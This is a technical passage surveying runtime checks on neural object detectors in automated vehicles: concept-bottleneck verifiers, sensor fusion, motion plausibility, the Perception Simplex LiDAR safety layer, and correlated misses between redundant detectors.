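The verifier cuts the box out of the image and resizes it. A filter then reduces the cut-out to its edges, which change little with colour or lighting. A small network scores the presence of ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. A second small network derives a class from these ten scores alone. If that class differs from the detector's, the verifier raises an alarm.

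Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck model, because all the information for the final decision has to pass through a few named concepts. When the verifier rejects a "person", an engineer can look up the scores and see, for example, that it found no head, arms or legs. The verifier needs only the image and the boxes, so in principle it works with any detector. (Developers can also put such a bottleneck inside the detector.)

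The colour filter made the verifier much more accurate in fog and snow. Keser and colleagues trained the verifier with and without it on Broden, a set of images with labelled objects and parts, and then degraded the test images with fog, snow, blur, noise and other effects at a medium strength. On clean images, the filter slightly lowered accuracy for people, from 89.3% to 87.4%. In fog, accuracy was 85% with the filter and 35% without it, and in snow it was 65% and 35%. Without the filter, accuracy for people never exceeded 36% across all nine effects. This test measured whether the verifier could classify a cut-out correctly, which is easier than telling a detector's false detections from its correct ones.

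The first results on that harder task were poor. The detector YOLOv5 processed everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, and the verifier had to flag ghosts, defined as reported objects that overlapped no labelled object of the same class. It flagged only 4% of about 3,000 ghost people and 12% of ghost cars. Keser and colleagues then inspected more than 50 of the ghosts it had not flagged and found that most came from missing, inaccurate or inconsistent labels. In many cases the detector had found a real person whom nobody had labelled, so the verifier was right not to flag the detection, but the evaluation counted this as an error.

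Labelling gaps make the 4% hard to interpret, and they would affect any other verifier tested on the same data. The method could also be used to find such gaps.

The second test used street scenes from KITTI and a detector named SqueezeDet. Here ghosts also included badly placed boxes that overlapped a real pedestrian with an IoU below 0.5 or a real car with an IoU below 0.7. Keser and colleagues tested the verifier as it was, and again after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). For the fine-tuning, they labelled SqueezeDet's boxes on about 3,700 images as correct or false.

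| Ghosts on KITTI | Precision of alarms | Recall of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, no fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Cars, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrians, no fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Pedestrians, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Without fine-tuning, the verifier is nearly useless for finding these ghosts. A box that cuts off a third of a car still contains wheels and windows, so checking for parts doesn't raise an alarm. With fine-tuning, the verifier catches almost all the pedestrian ghosts. But the experiment split KITTI's images at random, and images from the same drive can look very similar, so the recall of 0.95 may be somewhat inflated.

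Fine-tuning has other drawbacks. The verifier has learned from SqueezeDet's particular mistakes, so a new version of the detector may require new labels. The fine-tuned verifier also raises more alarms on correct reports. Of 100 pedestrian ghosts, it flags 95, but it wrongly flags 37 pedestrians that the detector reported correctly, which gives a precision of 0.72.

A verifier that is given only the cut-out cannot detect some errors. If a box contains half a car, the box may be misplaced, or a tree may be hiding the other half. Keser and colleagues suggest adding a margin around the box to show what is next to the object. A margin would not help with pictures of people, though. A life-size photograph on the side of a bus has a head and arms, so this verifier would probably accept it as a real person.

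### Combining evidence from several sensors

A second sensor can help reveal that a detected object is only a picture. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, mounted a poster of a car on a box and put it in the path of a test vehicle in a car park. The camera network reported a truck, but the LiDAR network recorded a sparse cluster of points and did not classify it as a vehicle.

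Under the rule being tested, a majority of the perception networks must confirm every object within a zone around the vehicle that grows with its speed. When the poster entered this zone, the networks' disagreement triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was right because there was a box on the road, and deleting the unconfirmed truck from the object list would have left the vehicle with no reported object to brake for. Two networks that disagree also have no majority. The trial was a demonstration, so it gives no rate of false alarms.

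A simple vote gives the same weight to every sensor, including one whose view is blocked. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, use Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that keeps "unknown" separate from "no". For each object, every sensor divides a total belief of 1 among three possibilities:

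$$m(\text{exists}) = r\,q \qquad m(\text{does not exist}) = r\,(1-q) \qquad m(\text{unknown}) = 1-r$$

The factor *r* describes whether the sensor can assess the object reliably. It combines the general trust in the sensor with checks that the object is within its field of view and not hidden behind something else. The factor *q* describes how believable the object is. It depends on how steadily the sensor has tracked the object, how far the object is from the road on a digital map, and whether its size and speed are within physical limits, which include a length of 25 metres and a speed of 80 m/s. An object 3.5 metres off the road keeps 37% of its score.

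To combine the beliefs of two sensors, the system multiplies them for every pair of possibilities, discards the pairs that contradict each other, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The probability that the object exists is then the belief in "exists" plus half the belief in "unknown".

Suppose a camera with *r* = 0.9 reports an object with *q* = 0.9. Its beliefs are 0.81 for "exists", 0.09 for "does not exist" and 0.10 for "unknown". The final probability depends on a second sensor with the same level of trust:

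| Second sensor | Probability that the object exists |
|---|---|
| Reports the object with *q* = 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Can't see that spot | 0.86 |
| Has a clear view but reports nothing | 0.32 |

The blocked sensor correctly has no influence. In the last case, the second sensor puts 0.9 on "does not exist" and 0.1 on "unknown", and most of the camera's belief is discarded as contradictory. This is the desired result if the object is a ghost, but a real object that the second sensor missed also ends up at 0.32, and a system that drops everything below 0.5 would delete it. The Tesla at Delray Beach had a cruder form of the same weakness, since its camera and radar had to agree before it would brake.

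Geissler and colleagues designed their scheme for roadside sensors and tested it in simulation. In one scenario, twelve radars covered a 600-metre stretch of motorway, and they turned one radar by a few degrees. The estimated existence probabilities dropped near that radar, and it missed more of the objects that the neighbouring radar detected. Fused evidence can therefore also indicate a faulty sensor, if the sensors' fields of view overlap and the fault lasts long enough to affect the averages.

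A developer can also train a network to combine the evidence instead of writing such rules by hand. *VaLID* (Vats, Nizam and Davis, 2024) uses a small network that receives a LiDAR box, the matching camera box, the two confidence scores and the overlap between the boxes. If no camera box matches, zeros take its place. The network outputs a probability that the LiDAR box is correct. In training, rejecting a real car counts ten times as heavily as accepting a false detection.

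On KITTI cars, this removed an average of 63.9% of the ghosts across several pairs of detectors. General-purpose camera detectors that had never trained on KITTI checked boxes about as well as one built for it, although they were clearly worse at finding cars themselves. Confirming a box that another sensor has proposed seems easier than finding the car, so a developer may not need a second specialised detector to check for ghosts.

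### Checking an object's motion

A verifier can also check how an object moves. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, calculate an object's acceleration and turn rate from two successive reports, predict where it should be, and compare that with its reported position. If the reported speed of a car jumps from 10 to 14 m/s within a tenth of a second, the implied acceleration is 40 m/s², about four times what ordinary tyres can deliver. The verifier flags the object after allowing for measurement error. It is designed to catch position errors of about 1 metre and speed errors of about 3 m/s, which are large enough to put a car in the wrong lane or make a walking pedestrian seem to stand still.

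A ghost can move as smoothly as a real car, so Buerkle and colleagues use LiDAR rather than motion to decide whether an object exists. They divide the surroundings into a grid and treat a reported object as a ghost if the LiDAR data show that no cell in its area is likely to be occupied. They also use LiDAR to check an object's position, though this check is less reliable when the network reports the object as closer to the vehicle than it is. They accept this because an object that seems too close makes the vehicle drive more cautiously.

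Engineers can write more elaborate rules in a formal language. *PerceMon* (2021) is a tool that checks a running system against rules about how objects in different frames relate in space and time. A rule could require that a pedestrian reported with high confidence reappear nearby in the next frame unless they were at the edge of the image. According to the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, others have turned rules of the highway code into such checks, or learned from data what box size to expect in each part of an image.

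Fixed limits can wrongly flag unusual road users as implausible. Geissler and colleagues apply a limit of 20 m/s (72 km/h) to any object under 2 metres in both length and width, because they assume that something so small is a pedestrian or a cyclist. A motorcycle on a motorway easily exceeds that speed, and its measured length can drop below 2 metres when another vehicle hides part of it.

A verifier that learns normal movement needs no such limits. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on the tracks of 18,253 objects from nuScenes. The network learns to predict a compact description of the hidden parts of each track from the visible parts. A standard anomaly detector then flags tracks whose descriptions differ from those of the training data.

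The method doesn't require labelled anomalies, which is an advantage because the most worrying anomalies are those nobody has thought of. But the experiments used only tracks with at least eight observations at two per second, or about four seconds of data. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels more than 50 metres in that time. Fertig and colleagues intend the flags for later analysis by the manufacturer and don't use them to control the vehicle.

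### No report, no check

A check on reported objects can only run on an object the detector has reported, and better physics or more training data won't change that. In the pseudocode of Vivekanandan and colleagues, every step is inside a loop over the detector's list. If the detector reports nothing, the loop never runs, and no energy is calculated to compare with 0.5.

A developer can still use such a verifier to reduce misses, by lowering the detector's score threshold and letting the verifier remove the extra ghosts. In the earlier scene with ten real objects, lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.20 produced one more correct report and two more ghosts. A perfect verifier would delete all three ghosts and leave nine correct reports, so recall would rise from 8/10 to 9/10 with no loss of precision, though the tenth object would still be missing. A real verifier would also make mistakes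 on the added candidates, and low-scoring boxes are probably the hardest to judge.

Combining sensors helps when at least one of them has reported the object. Geissler and colleagues record a miss whenever a sensor with a clear view fails to report something that another sensor has found. *A Multimodal Hybrid Late-Cascade Fusion Network for Enhanced 3D Object Detection* (Sgaravatti, Basla and colleagues, 2025) uses camera boxes to remove LiDAR ghosts and to recover objects that the LiDAR detector missed. The recovery step searches the region of space that each camera detection covers, so no search starts for an object that both detectors missed.

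### When the filter deletes a real object

Vivekanandan and colleagues show two cases in which their filter caused a miss by rejecting a real car that the detector had reported. In one, the car's movement had distorted the LiDAR points. A spinning LiDAR takes time to complete a sweep, so a moving car can leave smeared points that no model of a car will fit. In the other, sensor noise had spoiled the fitted shape. Without the filter, the planner would have received both detections.

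The same verifier treats a box as a ghost if Mask R-CNN has found no matching outline in the image. But MonoRUn and Mask R-CNN both work from the camera. If glare hides most of a car and MonoRUn still detects it, Mask R-CNN may well miss it. The verifier will then delete a correct box in the conditions where it is most valuable.

Vats and colleagues give the clearest figures on this trade-off, because they count the correct reports before and after filtering. These are the results for KITTI's hard setting, which includes small and heavily hidden cars:

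| LiDAR detector | Camera detector used for checking | Ghosts removed | Real cars deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | MonoDETR | 2,536 of 3,620 | 84 of 5,364 |
| PV-RCNN | YOLO-NAS | 2,655 of 3,620 | 86 of 5,364 |
| TED | MonoDETR | 1,249 of 1,848 | 215 of 5,425 |
| TED | YOLO-NAS | 820 of 1,848 | 45 of 5,425 |

The filter deleted real cars in every combination, even though the training had penalised this ten times as heavily as keeping a ghost. With TED and MonoDETR, it deleted 4% of the cars that TED had found. On the easy setting, where cars are large and in plain view, it deleted none of 1,434 with the same pair. The deleted cars were therefore distant or partly hidden, as a car pulling out from behind a parked van would be.

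Average precision does not reveal the problem. TED's score on the hard setting rose from 86.28% to 86.77% with MonoDETR as the checker, and to 86.64% with YOLO-NAS. MonoDETR deleted nearly five times as many real cars as YOLO-NAS but scored slightly higher because it also removed more ghosts. A developer choosing by average precision would therefore pick the checker that creates more misses.

A verifier can also keep a doubtful object and change its score or its box. Vats and colleagues multiply the confidence score of each box they keep by the verifier's probability, so a doubtful object stays on the list with a lower score unless a later threshold removes it. The radar verifier of Engert and colleagues rotates a poorly fitting box instead of deleting it. It judges the fit by where the radar echoes lie along the car's edges, how many there are and how strong they are. If it rotates the box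 wrongly, the planner still receives the car, but with the wrong heading.

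## Finding missed objects with an independent detector

To find an object that the network missed, a verifier has to search the scene itself. An independent detector makes its own list of objects from sensor data, without using the network's list, and then compares the two. If an object appears only on the detector's list, the network may have missed it. Buerkle and colleagues note that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor source, which in their design is the LiDAR grid.

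The second detector must also be trustworthy, but another large neural network would be as hard to verify as the first. Perception Simplex, by Bansal and colleagues, avoids this problem by giving the second detector a much easier task.

### An easier task for the second detector

Perception Simplex, like Synergistic Simplex, has two layers. The mission layer is ordinary driving software with neural networks. The experiments use Apollo 5.0, an open-source system from Baidu, for this layer. The safety layer uses a geometric algorithm to search LiDAR data for solid objects, and it can limit the vehicle's speed or apply the brakes.

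The safety layer does not classify objects, because a vehicle can avoid a collision without knowing what is in its way. Suppose obstacles cover the areas *O*<sub>1</sub> to *O<sub>M</sub>* of the road. The vehicle avoids them all if its position *x<sub>t</sub>* satisfies

$$x_t \notin O_1 \cup O_2 \cup \dots \cup O_M$$

at every moment *t*. Only the combined area matters. The safety layer doesn't even need to know where one obstacle ends and the next begins, so a car parked against a wall can count as a single object. Bansal and colleagues accept that classes help the vehicle predict movement and plan manoeuvres. They argue only that collision avoidance doesn't require them.

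They simplify the task in other ways too. An object's height matters only if the vehicle might fit underneath. The safety layer can ignore an object completely hidden behind another, because avoiding the nearer one also avoids the farther one. Distance errors matter only if the safety layer places an obstacle too far away, because the vehicle may then brake too late. The tests therefore allow any underestimate but limit overestimates to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance, which is 2.1 metres at 40 metres.

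Each obstacle is reduced to a line on the road, drawn through its nearest point, that the vehicle must not cross. The obstacle counts as detected if the safety layer gets the distance right and covers at least 75% of the line.

### From laser beams to a speed limit

The safety layer uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that separates obstacles from the road surface. A spinning LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, which measures a column of points at each step of its rotation. The lowest beam hits the road near the vehicle, and the higher beams reach farther. The algorithm works up each column, calculating the slope from each point to the next. On a level road the slope stays near zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the upper point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle. It then groups neighbouring marked points into boxes.

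Suppose one beam hits the road 20 metres away, and the next hits the back of a car half a metre farther on, 0.3 metres above the road. The slope between the points is arctan(0.3/0.5), or about 31 degrees, so the algorithm marks an obstacle. It would also mark an overturned truck, because the calculation doesn't depend on training examples.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when this method succeeds. If two beams hit an upright obstacle, the algorithm is certain to detect it, because the slope changes from 0 degrees on the road to some angle α at the first point on the obstacle, and then to 90 degrees at the second. One of those changes must be at least 45 degrees, far above the limit of 10. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if α exceeds 10 degrees.

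The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle generally has to be taller to be detected farther away. The exact minimum height follows a jagged curve, because the LiDAR has a limited number of beams. The researchers draw a straight line above the curve, which gives a simple condition:

$$y \geq ax + b$$

Here *y* is the obstacle's height, *x* is its distance, and *a* and *b* depend on the LiDAR and how high it is mounted. The algorithm will always detect an obstacle that meets this condition, provided the proof's assumptions hold. For the main LiDAR in Waymo's public dataset, which has 64 lasers and sits about 2.2 metres above the road, the exact minimum height stays below half a metre for obstacles up to 75 metres away.

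A developer can turn this into a speed limit. A safety standard would set the lowest obstacle that the vehicle must detect, and the condition then gives the distance at which detection is certain. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a distance *D* in which the vehicle has to stop. If it brakes at *a<sub>b</sub>* after a delay *L*, its highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(a_b L)^2 + 2a_b D} - a_b L$$

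In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues use a LiDAR with 32 lasers and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, to represent the back of a saloon car. They assume braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 0.1 metres, and arrive at a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This implies that *D* is about 21.1 metres:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{0.075^2 + 2 \times 7.5 \times 21.1} - 0.075 \approx 17.7\ \text{m/s}$$

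The LiDAR has a range of 100 metres, but the guarantee covers only about a fifth of that. If the beams are evenly spaced, they are about 1.3 degrees apart. At 100 metres, that leaves a vertical gap of 2.3 metres between neighbouring beams, which is large enough for a whole car to fit through.

The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. The team's own measurements show that detection took up to 38 milliseconds and the remaining checks up to 10. Using both hardly changes the limit, but weaker brakes, a longer delay or bad weather change it a great deal:

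| Conditions | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Published parameters | 64 km/h |
| Delay of 0.048 s, as measured | 63 km/h |
| Delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s² | 47 km/h |
| Published parameters in haze | 44 km/h |
| Published parameters in dense fog | 13 km/h |

The third row uses the delay and braking from the earlier stopping-distance example. The last two rows use Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb that haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth (10 metres here) and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth (1 metre).

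### Comparing the lists and overriding the planner

The safety layer compares the two lists whenever either one changes. For each obstacle it has found, it checks whether the network's detections cover the same line on the road. If they don't, and the obstacle is inside the safety zone, the safety layer brakes. It doesn't intervene for missed objects outside the zone or for any object the network has also found.

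Bansal and colleagues illustrate this last rule with a deer that jumps in front of the vehicle. If the network misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. If the network then detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the vehicle then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be better than crashing into other vehicles, but the safety layer cannot compare the two outcomes.

This reduces needless braking but also limits the protection. Such a safety layer would probably not have braked for the pedestrian at Tempe, because she was on the list.

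### Tests on recorded drives and in simulation

Bansal and colleagues tested the obstacle detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each obstacle once for every frame it appeared in. The team removed obstacles too close for the main LiDAR's lowest beam to reach the road in front of them, and then those that posed no risk of collision, which left 7,565.

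In an automatic comparison, the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and decided that in 153 cases the labelled box was too large or out of place. The other ten showed one vehicle in successive frames, which the algorithm had found but split into two boxes, so they concluded that it had missed none of these objects.

The real miss rate is less certain than that suggests. The same team designed the test and judged the 163 disputed cases. If all of those had been real misses, the rate would have been 2.2%. Zero misses in 7,565 independent trials would put the rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence, but these trials were not independent because successive frames show the same objects. The test also covered only labelled objects.

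In the simulation, a vehicle approached a stationary car at 5 to 40 m/s from a starting distance of 10 to 100 metres. The researchers deleted the stationary car from the network's output to imitate a miss. They compared the outcomes with those of a vehicle that braked from the first moment. A third set of runs used the mission layer alone, bringing the total to 2,400 runs.

At speeds below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer produced the same outcomes as immediate braking. Some runs still ended in collisions, because a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s can't stop for a car 10 metres ahead. Above 17.71 m/s, the safety layer had more collisions than immediate braking, since it sometimes detected the car too late. The simulation therefore supports the speed limit and shows that the override works, but it can't be used to estimate how often the two detectors would fail together, because every miss was artificial.

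### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles and, by extension, to those moving away. If a car approaches at 10 m/s while the vehicle brakes from 17.71 m/s, the car covers about 24 metres in the 2.4 seconds or so that the vehicle needs to stop. The vehicle would therefore have to detect the car from about 45 metres away, more than twice the guaranteed range. The safety layer will still brake for an approaching car when it detects one, but the vehicle may not stop in time.

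The LiDAR must also receive an echo from every solid surface within range. Dust, smoke, fog and rain can prevent this, as can surfaces that are very reflective, absorbent or transparent. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, at least 17 centimetres at 75 metres with Waymo's LiDAR. The lowest beam must hit the road before it reaches the obstacle, so other sensors have to cover the area next to the vehicle. A thin chain across a driveway, like those in Waymo's recall, could hang between two beams and be missed.

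The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The complete algorithm also filters out noise and groups points into boxes, and these later steps could remove or distort an obstacle the first step found. To guarantee the whole safety layer, a developer would have to extend the proof to these steps or omit them, and omitting them would cause more needless braking.

### Disagreement between frames or cameras

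The flicker check by Kang and colleagues finds missed objects without a second kind of sensor, by comparing one detector's output across video frames. An earlier system by Ramanagopal and colleagues compares both video frames and the images from two cameras.

The system looks for two kinds of disagreement. The first is between consecutive frames. A tracker follows each detected car into the next frame, and the system flags the tracked position if the detector finds nothing there. The second is between the images from a stereo pair, two cameras mounted side by side. The system calculates how far each object shifts between the two images, uses that shift to map the right camera's detections onto the left image, and flags any that have no match there.

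Many flags are false, for example because the tracker has drifted or the detection in the other image was false. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to separate real misses from false flags, using simple features such as the flagged box's position, size and overlap with other boxes. They trained the whole system on images from a video game and tested it on real street scenes from KITTI. With the best of three detectors, the classifier reached an average precision of 0.94 for flags from tracking and 0.88 for flags from the stereo pair. Treating every flag as a miss gave 0.87 and 0.81.

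The two methods often found different errors. On KITTI, tracking flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo comparison flagged 1,509, but only 493 appeared in both sets. A vehicle with two cameras therefore gains from using both methods.

The score of 0.94 measures how well the classifier sorted the flags, not the share of missed cars that the system found. A car that the detector never reported in any image produced no flag. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Hu makes the same criticism in *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* and adds that the method may not cover objects missing in consecutive frames or faults that affect both stereo cameras at once.

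Hu, who works for General Motors, proposes comparing the detector with outside references instead, such as other sensors, other vehicles or a shared model of the surroundings. The method assumes these references are correct, but Hu points out that they may be wrong in practice. For example, an outdated shared model would make the verifier report a car as missed after it had driven away.

### Comparing a camera network with a LiDAR network

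The Function Monitor, which stopped Aslam and colleagues' test vehicle for a box with a car poster, compares the outputs of two neural networks. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm of an earlier version. The algorithm removes every object outside the safety zone from both networks' object lists, then compares the remaining objects by class, distance, width and height. If an object has no match, or the differences are too large, the monitor reports an inconsistency.

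The researchers tried this on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. They placed a wooden figure where the LiDAR camera detected it but the stereo camera didn't. The monitor raised an alarm only when the figure was inside the safety zone. A traffic light that both networks detected caused no alarm. These scenes confirm that the logic works as written, but they give no error rates.

If both lists are empty, the algorithm reports that they are consistent, whether the road is empty or both networks have missed the same pedestrian. Such shared failures were more likely in the model car because both networks used the YOLO Nano design and took their distances from the same LiDAR camera. If that camera measured a distance wrongly, the error would appear in both lists and the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

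The 2026 design includes a fallback that doesn't use neural networks. It groups LiDAR points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. An anomaly monitor is meant to switch to this fallback when the scene contains something unlike the training data. The team has not yet tested the switch on the vehicle. Even if the switch works, it won't help when both networks miss an object in a scene that seems similar to the training data. The geometric detector in Perception Simplex runs all the time, so it doesn't need such a trigger.

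### Identifying the module that is wrong

When two detectors disagree, a vehicle that has to keep driving needs to know which one to trust, but this may not matter if the vehicle only needs to stop.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, calculate how much redundancy this requires. They draw each module's output as a point and each consistency test between two outputs as an arrow. A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty output, as long as no more than κ are faulty. For *n* outputs, this requires

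$$\kappa \leq \frac{n-1}{2}$$

At least κ other outputs must also test each output, and there is a further condition on how the tests connect them. Two detectors can therefore reveal a fault but not locate it. Locating one fault requires at least three detectors, and locating two requires at least five.

Tests across time can raise the number of faults the system can locate. The researchers modelled Apollo's camera, LiDAR, radar and the module that combines them, and found that the tests could locate one fault. When they included the previous frame and tested each output against earlier ones, the system could locate two. But each frame's output counts separately, so a camera that misses an object in both frames already produces two faults.

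They tested their monitor in a simulation based on a 2020 crash in Taiwan, in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 14 of 20 runs, and each of these ended in a collision. The monitor classed a disagreement as severe if it concerned an object in the vehicle's own lane:

| Scenario | Severe alarms that were correct | Average time from failure to impact |
|---|---|---|
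| Clear, midday | 100% | 4.17 s |
| Clear, night | 99.42% | 3.65 s |
| Rain and fog | 91.53% | 4.04 s |
| Traffic | 94.96% | 4.11 s |

In rain, Apollo sometimes reported patches of wet road as obstacles, which caused false alarms. In every row, the correct and false alarms add up to 100%, so the percentages seem to describe only the alarms that the monitor raised. They do not show how many dangerous misses the monitor failed to detect, although the researchers say that it would have prevented nearly all the collisions.

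In a second experiment, the researchers fed Apollo false GPS readings, which caused a second fault by corrupting its estimate of the vehicle's position. The monitor detected a failure in every run, but it identified both faulty outputs in only 46% of them. Without tests across time, it never identified both. Locating both was difficult because the system only had enough redundancy to locate one fault.

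### When both detectors miss the same object

An independent detector can't help with an object that it also misses, so its value depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose the network misses 1% of objects and the second detector misses 5%. If their misses are independent, both miss

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

or 0.05% of objects. This is one object in 2,000, compared with one in 100 for the network alone.

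Now suppose that a tenth of the network's misses have a cause that also blinds the second detector. These alone make up 0.1% of all objects. The second detector still misses 5% of the network's other misses, which adds 0.045%:

$$0.01 \times \big(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05\big) = 0.00145$$

The joint rate is 0.145%, nearly three times the rate for independent misses. Improving the second detector now has little effect, because most of the joint misses come from the shared cause:

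| Share of the network's misses with a shared cause | Second detector's miss rate otherwise | Objects that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.145% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.109% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0975% |

Halving the shared share helps more than making the second detector five times better.

Developers have a strong reason to hope their sensing systems fail independently, because they would then need far less test data. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for at most one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. Showing this directly would take about a billion examples, but if the systems are nearly independent, about 100,000 are enough to test each one separately. Separate tests can't confirm that the systems are independent, because an object missed by more than one system counts as an ordinary miss in each test.

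The paper accepts that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but argues that they cause different errors. In fog, a camera may miss an object, while a LiDAR reports a ghost object where the beam hits particles in the air. This is only partly right, because the LiDAR can miss the object too. Bansal and colleagues note that bad weather can also weaken a laser echo until the sensor no longer records it.

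Both detectors can also miss the same object for reasons other than weather. A parked van can hide a child from both sensors. A pedestrian in dark clothing at night may give the camera little contrast and the LiDAR a weak echo. Two networks trained on the same labels may both miss a type of object that nobody labelled. The sensors may also share a power supply, a clock or a calibration, so one fault spoils both outputs.

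In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often neural networks make errors on the same inputs. They trained networks to classify small images and varied the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60 between their errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always failed together.

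For two detectors with miss rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate is

$$p_{\text{both}} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each detector misses 1% of objects and the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.60, both miss about 0.6% of objects, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. The second detector would then catch only about 40% of the first one's misses. In the example with miss rates of 1% and 5%, a correlation of 0.04 raises the joint rate from 0.05% to about 0.145%.

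Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation between the errors to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Imitating different sensors helped more. Each network received a different two-dimensional view of the same three-dimensional digit, which made the errors less correlated, but still not enough for the system to perform as well as independent detectors would.

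The figure of 0.60 doesn't apply directly to a camera network and a geometric LiDAR algorithm, because digits are much simpler than street scenes and all the detectors in these experiments were neural networks. The camera network and the LiDAR algorithm have less in common, since the network may fail on an unfamiliar shape, while the algorithm fails on objects that are too low, thin or gently sloped. This is a good reason to choose a second detector with a different sensor and a different method, but a developer still has to measure how often the two fail together.

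The measurement needs a large set of labelled encounters in the safety zone. With the rates in the example, 100,000 encounters would produce about 50 joint misses if the detectors were independent and about 145 with the shared cause. In 1,000 encounters, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 1.45, too close to tell apart. The set must also include fog, darkness and partly hidden objects, because a test on clear days would leave out many shared causes.

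## Predicting misses from signals inside the network

A second detector adds cost, and it may miss the same objects as the first. Some researchers therefore look for signs of missed objects in the detector's intermediate activity, which requires no extra sensor. The network's first layers, called the backbone, turn the image's pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers whose values depend on the edges, textures and shapes in the image. Later layers use these maps to produce the list of detected objects. If a pedestrian produces a response in the feature maps but no entry in the object list, a verifier that reads the maps may be able to raise an alarm.

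Signals inside the network can only predict a miss if the network responds to the object at some stage and then loses it, so the stage where it loses the object matters.

### Five ways to lose an object

In *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), Miller, Moghadam and colleagues traced missed objects through two detectors. Faster R-CNN first proposes about 1,000 boxes per image that may contain an object, then examines each one. RetinaNet skips this step and examines a dense grid of boxes, 163,206 for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. Both detectors then adjust the boxes, score them for every class and delete duplicates.

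An object can drop out at any of these steps. The table shows how often each mechanism caused a miss on COCO, where Faster R-CNN missed 29% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 33%:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | No candidate box fits the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor | The adjustment moves a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
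| Background classification | A box fits the object, but its score is too low for every class | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Interclass classification | A box fits the object, but only a wrong class scores high enough | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Classifier calibration | The detector deletes a correct box as a duplicate of a worse one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

A box "fits" here if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5, and a score is high enough if it reaches 0.3.

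In the last mechanism, the detector discards an accurate box when it removes duplicates. Suppose the network produces two boxes for the 4-metre car from the earlier example. One is half a metre too far forward and scores 0.6, and the other is 1.5 metres too far forward and scores 0.7. The boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.6, so the detector treats them as duplicates and keeps the one with the higher score. That box has an IoU of only 0.45 with the car, so the car counts as missed.

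Miller and colleagues found that most missed detections come from the classifier, which scores the boxes, and that the part of the network that positions the boxes rarely fails.

The share of misses due to each cause differed greatly between COCO and images from robots. In one robot dataset, a person turned books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot. Confusion between classes caused about 56% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64% of RetinaNet's, probably because the training images showed few such viewpoints. In another, robots searched tunnels for survivors and equipment, and mistaking objects for background caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. On low-light photographs from the internet, the shares were fairly similar to COCO's.

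The tunnel result may differ partly because the researchers trained those detectors on the robot team's own images instead of COCO. Neither robot dataset includes roads, so a developer of driving software would have to repeat the count with their own detector and recordings to learn which repairs are worthwhile. Eliminating every mechanism except background classification would remove about 41% of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO, but only about 17% in the tunnels.

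### Which losses leave a trace

A background failure leaves a box in the right place with a low score. The missed object with a box scored at 0.28, in the earlier scene with ten real objects, is an example. A calibration failure leaves even more evidence, since a correct box with a sufficient score existed until the detector removed duplicates. After a regressor failure, a verifier could still find the unadjusted box.

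When the network confuses one class with another, the object usually still appears on the object list, but under the wrong class. An output-triggered verifier can check that entry, so class confusion is the only mechanism for which reading the network's internals may be unnecessary.

Proposal failures are the hardest to trace because no box fits the object, even with a low score. The tenth object in the earlier scene is probably a proposal failure. The only remaining evidence would be a response in the feature maps.

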